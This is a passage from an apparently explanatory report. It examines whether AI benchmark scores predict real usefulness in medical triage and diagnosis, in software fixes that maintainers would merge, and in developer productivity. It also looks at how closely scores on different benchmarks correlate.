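The three models date from 2024, and the participants were healthy volunteers who earned £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache doesn't need a scenario to know when it started, and has a stronger reason to get the answer right. But a patient may be frightened, in pain or too embarrassed to mention a symptom. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

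Several tests of newer models measured the models' own advice, not what people did with it. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* (2025) tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each, asking them to choose between emergency care, other professional care and self-care. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* was a blinded comparison of three models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the best answers, but all three models sometimes underestimated how urgent a problem was.

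In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT Health, a consumer version of ChatGPT, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. These figures may partly reflect how the researchers posed the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which used rewritten cases, makes that argument in its title. Such an effect would be consistent with the large effects of question format on medical exam scores.

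A more basic problem is that a model may not recognize when it needs more information. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the researchers cut the patient's history to 20% of the full information, the models should have declined to decide much more often, but the share of cases in which they did so rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. Sivanathan and several co-authors work at the company Atman Labs.

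Language models don't seem to be inherently poor at questioning patients, though. Google built a system called AMIE specifically for medical conversations, and Tu and colleagues (2025) compared it with 20 primary care doctors. AMIE and the doctors used text chat to interview actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in Nature Medicine, AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 78% of the scenarios and the doctors' in 66%.

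The doctors were not used to working by text chat, and Sivanathan and colleagues object that an actor reciting a case does not forget or hold back information as a patient might. AMIE has since interviewed 100 real patients before urgent care appointments, but clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care. A system like this might well have done better than GPT-4o in the Oxford trial, but we couldn't tell from its exam scores, because they don't measure its distinguishing ability to ask questions.

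### Diagnosing patients from their records

The best evidence that models can do more than pass exams comes from a study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) describes how they tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency room. The model and attending physicians each gave a second opinion when the patient arrived, when the patient first saw a doctor, and when the patient was admitted to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model.

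When patients arrived and their records contained the least information, o1 gave the correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67.1% of them (51 patients), compared with 55.3% (42 patients) for the better physician. The difference is nine patients, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The gap narrowed at the later stages.

This result is evidence that models can do well on more than tidy questions. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that the models still diagnose well with real clinical data. But he compared the technology to "a second set of eyes" and did not think it could replace doctors, who also examine patients and investigate.

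The records were messier than an exam question, but the clinicians who wrote them had already met the patient, asked questions and decided what to write down. In the Oxford trial, that was the user's job. Emergency doctors also have to decide how urgently to treat a patient, often before they know the diagnosis. Sivanathan and colleagues note that o1 was not significantly better than the physicians at including the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

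In *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, Ferber and colleagues (2026) let AI agents request information from hospital records. In a comparison on 311 emergency cases, the agents diagnosed 87.8% correctly, while physicians diagnosed 78.1%. The agents also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3% for physicians. However, the cases covered only eight diagnoses, and the researchers generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay.

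Such wins over doctors may not be typical. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models. The models outperformed people in only a third of head-to-head comparisons, and did so less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced. Many of those studies must have used models that are now out of date.

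### Listing possibilities and avoiding harm

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) took 21 models through 29 cases step by step, from the first symptoms to treatment. They tested the final diagnosis separately from the differential diagnosis, which is the list of possible diagnoses a doctor keeps before reaching one. The models were best at the final diagnosis and worst at the differential, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions.

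The high failure rate is partly due to strict scoring, since a model passed a question only if it selected every correct option and no incorrect one. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, so many of the failed answers probably missed one correct option or included one incorrect one. No doctors answered the same questions, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. The study is therefore better evidence of where models are relatively weak than of how they compare with doctors.

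Rao and colleagues also proposed a new overall score, the area of a five-sided chart with one corner for each type of question. They argue that it reveals differences that plain accuracy hides. A model with 85% accuracy on every type would score 0.85², or about 0.72, so the new scores look lower only because they measure area. They are also more spread out than the accuracy scores, but the ranking of models is almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

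The NOHARM benchmark measures safety more directly. Wu and colleagues (2025) built it from 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, about three times each. A model could do harm by recommending something dangerous or by leaving out something necessary. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that the recommendations of 31 models had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

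Safety on NOHARM was only moderately correlated with scores on existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks. If the correlation were 0.6, for example, knowledge scores would account for 36% of the variation in safety between models. That would be enough to help rule out weak models, but too little to choose the safest of several strong ones.

This is consistent with the lack of correlation in the Oxford trial, because NOHARM compares many models with one another, while the Oxford researchers mostly compared topics. A model that knows more medicine may give safer advice on average, even if its exam score on one condition poorly predicts how its users will handle that condition.

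### Two rankings of tools for doctors

Doctors can consult general models such as ChatGPT or specialized products such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which draw on medical literature. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared the two kinds on 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench, and the general models scored higher. OpenAI created HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors.

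Nature Medicine later published the study as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, along with its peer reviews. One reviewer objected that the models might have seen the public questions in training, and that an OpenAI model had graded answers to an OpenAI benchmark on which another OpenAI model was among the top scorers. In response, the researchers used three companies' models as graders. They also added 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its internal GPT service. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them.

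On these real queries, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 3.52, while OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. As on the benchmarks, the general models scored higher than the clinical tools. But the differences within each group were not significant, so the results match the benchmarks on only one comparison, the one between the two groups. That is little evidence that a few extra points on MedQA mean better answers for doctors.

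A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers, and OpenEvidence came first on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. On accuracy, the physicians preferred its answer more often than the other one by 24.7 percentage points. That margin was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and −21.1 points for GPT-5.5.

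| | Vishwanath and colleagues, final version | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real queries | A hospital system's GPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Number of queries | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12 | 149 |
| Task | Rate each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose between two answers |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Through its website | Through a direct software connection |
| Higher-rated systems | General models | OpenEvidence |

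In each study, the winner was the kind of tool doctors had originally sent the queries to. Doctors may ask different things of different tools, and each tool may be better at what its own users ask. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also came first when Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, though by a smaller margin. AI grading doesn't explain the reversal, since the AI graders in the second study mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best.

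The physicians may have favored longer answers. In the second study, they rated every system's answers more accurate than the competing answers, on balance, when its answers were the longer ones, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one 83.4% of the time. The physicians took a median of about two minutes per comparison, so they can't have checked many facts.

Commercial interests complicate the dispute. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the first study and accused the researchers of having earlier sought access to its software for a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed relevant interests. OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the second study, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the survey.

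Both studies measured what doctors thought of the answers. Neither recorded whether a doctor who read them would have treated a patient differently.

### Doctors working with a model

Randomized trials have measured whether AI improves doctors' decisions on written cases. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors six diagnostic cases. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors five cases about treatment and other management decisions. In both trials, some of the doctors could use GPT-4. McDuff and colleagues (2025) had 20 doctors work on difficult published cases with a specially trained Google model. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of combining a doctor's judgment with a model's.

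In the nephrology trial, Bentegeac and colleagues tested 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, on complex cases that included images. Participants in the AI group first gave their own diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | Model alone | Share of the model's lead that doctors gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
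| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The last column shows the doctors' improvement as a share of the improvement needed to match the model. In the diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues, for example, doctors improved by 2 of the 18 points needed, and that gain could be due to chance. The scores in different rows measure different things, so a higher percentage in one trial does not mean better medicine than in another.

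GPT-4 produced almost no gain in one trial and nearly the largest possible gain in another. No exam score could have predicted both results. The type of task and the comparison group probably both made a difference. Doctors without AI in the 2024 trial could use conventional reference sources, while those in the nephrology trial had nothing to consult, which made it easier for the AI group to outperform them.

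Expert knowledge evidently doesn't guarantee that a person will recognize a correct suggestion. In the nephrology trial, there were 178 cases where a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. In the Oxford trial, too, about half or more of the users failed to name a relevant condition that had come up in the conversation.

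Before seeing any suggestions, the AI group got 25.4% of the cases right, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI, perhaps because they put less effort into a first answer they knew they could change. The AI group's rise from 25.4% to 57.5% therefore probably overstates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between 57.5% and the other group's 37.2% is a better estimate.

Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5's suggestion was also correct, so this figure does not measure how well doctors resist bad advice.

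Losses of this kind occur outside medicine too. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to Fraser's summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), the combination did slightly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, especially when the task was to make a decision. Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, and the nephrologists with GPT-5 failed to meet it even though they did much better than those without GPT-5.

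A model's higher score when working alone doesn't show that it should make decisions by itself, because all five trials used written cases in which someone had already collected and organized the facts. Letting it decide alone would also leave some harmful advice unchecked, though a human check doesn't guarantee safety. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of AI advice in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases but included a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of patient visits. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of those visits, or about one visit in 22 overall. A follow-up review found that no patient was harmed as a result.

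Few studies have followed patients in this way. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the dispute over OpenEvidence, told Spichak that there was "insufficient evidence" that any of these systems would improve patients' outcomes.

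## Do coding benchmark scores show that a model writes usable software?

AI's work is easier to check in software than in medicine. Developers can run a program as soon as a model has written it, and open-source projects publish their code, bug reports, proposed fixes and which fixes they accepted. Researchers can therefore compare an automated grader's verdict on AI-written code with the judgment of the people who would have to maintain it. In the most careful comparison, which covers models up to late 2025, maintainers would not have accepted about half of the fixes that passed the automated grader.

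### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified was the standard coding benchmark for most of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each problem began as a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer later resolved it with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The benchmark pairs the report or request with the project's code as it was just before that change.

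One benchmark problem comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's check on new usernames wrongly accepted names that ended with a line break. A model receives the bug report and Django's code, and has to find and rewrite the faulty lines. The official fix changes the last characters of a search pattern in two places.

The automated grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second set passed before the change and must still pass, which catches fixes that break something else. If any test fails, the model gets no credit for the problem.

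The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, included many problems with vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers assigned to each. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that passed this review.

Although it had serious faults, this design avoids much of what critics disliked about the bar exam. The tasks come from actual work, the model has no answer choices to guess from, and it must find the relevant code in a large project.

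### Why OpenAI abandoned it

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It picked the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

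The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The bug report never mentions that name, so a working fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, one pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, but the benchmark described only one and tested all three.

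The 59.4% figure applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI selected. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best model's score. OpenAI's selection also made it hard to find tests that accept bad fixes, because such tests tend to produce successes and OpenAI was examining problems with many failures.

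OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem benchmark, slightly more than the six-month improvement in the best score.

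OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and look for signs that they had memorized the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of the Django username problem, produced the new search pattern and the lines where it belonged.

This is much stronger evidence of memorization than researchers found for medical exams, where the models rarely completed a question in its original words. A public repository contains the solution as well as the question, and developers train models on such repositories. But OpenAI did not publish a count of the memorized problems, so nobody can subtract them from a score. Its conclusion that further gains "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" is reasonable for the last few points, but it doesn't imply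 that the models' earlier progress on the benchmark wasn't real.

### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited these tasks too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review of each flagged task by five engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

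A broken task can make a model's score too low or too high. The pylint test makes a model look worse than it is because it rejects working code. A test can also check too little. If the same bug occurs in two places and the test covers only one, a model that fixes only that place passes even though the bug remains in the other. The human reviewers named insufficient testing as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

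These errors do not simply cancel out. Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks, 30 of them broken, on which a model passes 80. Its success rate on the 70 sound tasks depends on how many broken ones it passed:

| Broken tasks passed | Sound tasks passed | Success rate on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 100% |
| 20 of 30 | 60 of 70 | 86% |
| 24 of 30 | 56 of 70 | 80% |
| 30 of 30 | 50 of 70 | 71% |

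A model that scores 80% could therefore have solved anywhere from 71% to 100% of the tasks that work properly. For a model that scores 75%, the range is 64% to 100%, so the lower-scoring model could be better at programming. Adding more tasks of the same quality wouldn't narrow these ranges.

The first row also shows that a model can't reach 80% without passing at least ten broken tasks. In the real benchmark, a score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If the engineers were right about the 249 broken tasks, only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Insufficient testing was the main problem in about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 that the model passed despite some other fault. It may have guessed an unstated requirement from the surrounding code or remembered the published fix, or the reviewers may have labeled some sound tasks as broken. OpenAI found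 contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but less often than in its predecessor, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

However, broken tasks can't account for the whole rise in scores. Even if the early model had failed all 249 broken tasks and the later model had passed them all, that would explain 34 of the 57 points. The other 23 points would have to come from the sound tasks, where the success rate must have risen by at least 35 percentage points. Either models became much better at these tasks or they had memorized many of them.

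### What the people in charge of the code would accept

Even flawless tests would check only whether the code works. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge (accept into the main code), also care whether others can read the code and whether it will cause trouble later. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, studied this difference in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026.

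METR had four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Two maintain the machine learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. The changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025.

Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the grader was rejecting good work. It had done so on only one of the 27 problems involved. This suggests that failing grades are usually correct, though the sample is too small to contradict OpenAI's findings about the hardest problems.

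The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, without being told who or what wrote each one. They would have merged 68% of them, although their projects had accepted them all. Reviewers' tastes differ, and a project's standards may change. A fair estimate of the models' performance has to allow for this rejection rate among human-written fixes.

Averaged over the five models, about 56% of the attempts passed the tests and about 21% would have been merged, a difference of 35 points. The maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human fixes. To correct for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided the models' merge rate by that 68%, which reduced the average difference to 24 points.

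The correction is based on only 47 fixes, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty from this small sample. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected difference between about 18 and 30 points. There is therefore a real difference, though its exact size is uncertain.

For each rejected change, the maintainers gave a main reason:

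- *Core functionality:* the change did not properly solve the problem or had bugs of its own.
- *Breaks other code:* it solved the problem but damaged another part of the project.
- *Code quality:* it was badly written, wordy or out of line with the project's standards.

Rejections for core functionality are the most damaging for the benchmark, because they mean that the tests accepted a fix that an expert thought did not work. The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing fixes that didn't work. With Claude Opus 4, many fixes for problems where earlier attempts had failed the tests were rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models by this standard.

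A maintainer might reject a nearly finished change over a small detail, so METR also counted a change as successful if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard. The models' success rate was still only about half their rate under the automated grader, so objections to small details can't explain most of the difference.

### How fair was the comparison?

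Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Human contributors usually revise their code after feedback, and the human fixes in the study were the final, accepted versions. METR thinks better instructions could have solved many of the quality problems. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes, which were already part of their projects.

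Other features of the study favored the models. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though projects normally expect contributors to include tests. The problems were also small, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. But the maintainers could not use their projects' usual automatic checks, so some of their decisions may have been wrong.

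A rejected change, like a flawed legal memo, can still save time if it is quick to repair. METR's result is a reason not to read a 60% score as "resolves 60% of bugs without help", but it doesn't measure how much time the rejected fixes, or the failed attempts at the other 40%, would save or waste.

The study also does not establish whether the difference is growing. The automated score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the corrected merge rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and METR calls this weak evidence. When METR included only models that led the benchmark at their release, the figure fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

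### How much of the gap remains in 2026?

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's comparison using 2026 models. As of mid-November, METR's *Notes*, its list of research updates, includes no new version. The 24-point figure therefore describes models that are at least a year old. Newer work measures the gap in other ways and shows that it hasn't closed.

*SWE-Gate* (September 2026) is a benchmark that turns what reviewers required of real code changes into separate tests. For example, a reviewer might have required a fix to stay compatible with existing code. Many of the AI-written fixes that passed the ordinary tests failed these additional ones.

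*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether code is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. It comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided their requirements into "blockers", which a change must meet before they would merge it, and less important marks of quality. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the requirements it meets.

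The maintainers tried to prevent the errors that OpenAI found in other benchmarks. Each task's author wrote a deliberately incomplete solution to check whether it would pass, and an unusual but correct one to check whether it would fail. When a model chooses a different name for a function, another AI model adjusts the tests to match. AI models also grade the style of the code, which introduces some error. Cognition keeps the tasks private, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that a later version gives zero to any run in which the model looked up the solution online.

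One task asked for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The result looks the same on the screen, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changes how the function displays warnings, only the first line will change. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed. Whether such code is usable depends on whether one means running it or maintaining it.

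In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 53.3% on a revised version, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Because of the revision, the two scores are only roughly comparable. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with stricter requirements, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%.

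Because a solution can earn at most full marks, a score of 45.5% means at least 45.5% of the model's solutions cleared every blocker. It doesn't mean the rest were useless. Nor does it show that people would have done better, because Cognition reports no scores for human contributors. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers kept finding overlooked cases in the originals. Some of the code that people merged might therefore fail this benchmark.

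Cognition's two posts have results for three of the same models:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | SWE-2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.9% | 92.8% | 88.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | 73.0% | 68.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 44.2% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | 23.9% | 17.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 57.9% | 27.3% | 21.5% |

METR could measure the gap between working and acceptable code only because it judged the same changes by both standards. The tasks differ from row to row, so subtracting one row from another would not give that gap.

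The table suggests that Terminal-Bench 2.1 is saturated. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, beats GPT-6 Astra on it but scores less than half as high on Terminal-Bench 4. The newer benchmark uses detailed instructions and hidden tests, and no maintainer judges the code, yet it separates the three models much as FrontierCode 2.0 does. Older benchmarks may therefore fall short partly because they are too easy, not because they rely on tests. However, the comparison covers only three models, and SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3.

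### Do developers finish sooner with AI?

METR's uplift studies measure whether AI still saves time after developers check and fix its work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of the first study, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in large, established projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

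Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but Dubach (2026) points out that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. The result surprised METR and outside experts because the leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR later wrote that the low merge rates make the result slightly less surprising.

The trial tested AI where it could help least, because the developers already knew their projects very well. AI slowed them down despite its respectable benchmark score, but it might not have slowed a newcomer to the same project or someone starting a new one.

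METR began a second round in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results for both groups suggested AI sped developers up, the opposite of the first round's finding, but neither group's result was statistically significant.

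| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of them, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Becker and colleagues consider these later figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

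For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six to nine hours each and four to two hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 62. If she withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will show a saving of 10% instead of 38%.

METR (2026) therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that developers in early 2026 gained more from AI than developers did a year earlier. But it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. Some developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running, so even the recorded hours are doubtful.

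A newer survey avoids the problem of finding people willing to work without AI, but it relies on workers' own estimates. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. According to O'Reilly, the technology publisher, the answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. The workers may be right, but the developers in the first trial were also confident, and they were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

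The other is a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that newer models help more on such a task. It can't show how either group would have done without AI, and a computer can measure a script's speed but not how pleasant its code is to maintain.

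### From more code to more software

The gap between writing code and getting it accepted also appears across whole companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both AI assistants and more independent agents raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise as much.

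Chen and Stratton attribute the shortfall for agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. One would expect this if METR's findings applied outside open source, with models producing many changes that work but aren't yet acceptable. Agents still raised productivity, which would be hard to explain if most of their code had been worthless.

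MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* likewise describes developers who write much more code with AI but don't release correspondingly more software. O'Reilly cites an analysis of 28 million runs of automatic code checks by CircleCI, a company that runs such checks. Activity rose 59%, but activity on the main version of the code fell 7% for the median team. The two figures may not be comparable, since the first appears to cover all teams together, and a few very active teams could account for the increase.

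Even if a model's code were perfect, a project would speed up less than the coding does, because writing code is only part of the work. Dubach puts it at 25% to 35% of software development. At 30%, a model that doubled the speed of writing code would shorten a 100-day project to 85 days. If the extra code added 15 days of review, the project would take as long as before.

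## Do benchmark scores rank models by a general ability that carries over to other tasks?

Scores on different benchmarks agree closely. Models that do well in mathematics tend to do well in programming and general knowledge too. This is the best statistical evidence that benchmarks measure something broader than skill at a single test, since scores that mostly reflected practice on one test would have little to do with scores on others. It is less clear what that something is, or whether it extends to tasks that have no benchmark.

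### How closely scores agree

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks two at a time using rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The notes on method mention 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, probably by mistake.)

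If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time. The figure is about 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for benchmarks in different categories, so a change of subject makes little difference.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern using the methods psychologists use on intelligence tests. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The 12 tests covered common sense, arithmetic, reading and specialist knowledge. Many of the models were close copies, so they removed similar ones in stages until 591 were left. The larger samples from earlier stages gave very similar results.

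All the tests correlated positively, and Ilić and Gignac found a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores. The average correlation was 0.73, as Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?* Human intelligence tests typically correlate less strongly, at 0.45 to 0.50.

Ilić and Gignac did not conclude that the models are intelligent. The general factor might reflect what they call achievement, or expertise acquired through training, and correlations between tests can't show whether it reflects that or intelligence. Achievement would help mainly with tasks that resemble the training, while intelligence in their sense would also help with unfamiliar ones.

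### Putting every model on one scale

Because benchmarks agree so well, Epoch AI combines them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind it:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

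The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is steep for a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard.

Ho and colleagues anchored the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of reading and common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The table combines their ability estimates for three models with an invented benchmark that has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

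| Model | Ability | Expected score on WinoGrande | Expected score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89.0% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93.4% | 64.6% |

The two steps in ability are almost the same size, 0.49 and 0.56. Both look small on WinoGrande. On the harder benchmark, the first step adds about 14 points and the second about 48. Someone who saw only that benchmark might mistake the second step for a sudden breakthrough.

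We can also use the formula to calculate a model's ability from its score. A new model that scores 90% on the invented benchmark must have an ability of 2.5 + ln(0.9/0.1)/4, or about 3.05. We could then predict, without running the test, that it would score about 95% on WinoGrande.

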